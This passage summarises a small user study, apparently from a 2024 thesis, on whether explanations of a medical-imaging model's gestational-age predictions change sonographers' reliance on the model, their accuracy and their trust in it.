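If a participant first estimates 200 days, the model predicts 220, and the participant then changes the estimate to 213, the weight given to the model's prediction is 13/20 = 0.65. The average weight was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, which is not a significant difference.

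Moving towards the model's estimate is appropriate only if that estimate is closer to the truth than the person's own. In the example, it would be appropriate if the true age were 230 days, but over-reliance if it were 195. Nicolson and colleagues measured how often people moved towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, or did not when it was further away. People did this 65.8% of the time without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference. They still became slightly more confident in their own estimates.

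Individual results varied widely around the averages. Six participants became more accurate with explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more. Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. Some of the variation may be due to chance or practice, since explanations always came in the last round and no group repeated the task without them.

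Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1. With ten participants, neither change was significant. *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024), the thesis that includes the study, states more strongly that explanations can reduce trust and performance when they do not match how users reach their own decisions. The participants' comments suggest how this could happen. Sonographers normally work from measurements, and one found that the highlighted regions were often unrelated to the image. Another, whose error grew by 4.4 days, lost interest in the algorithm's estimates and stopped looking at them.
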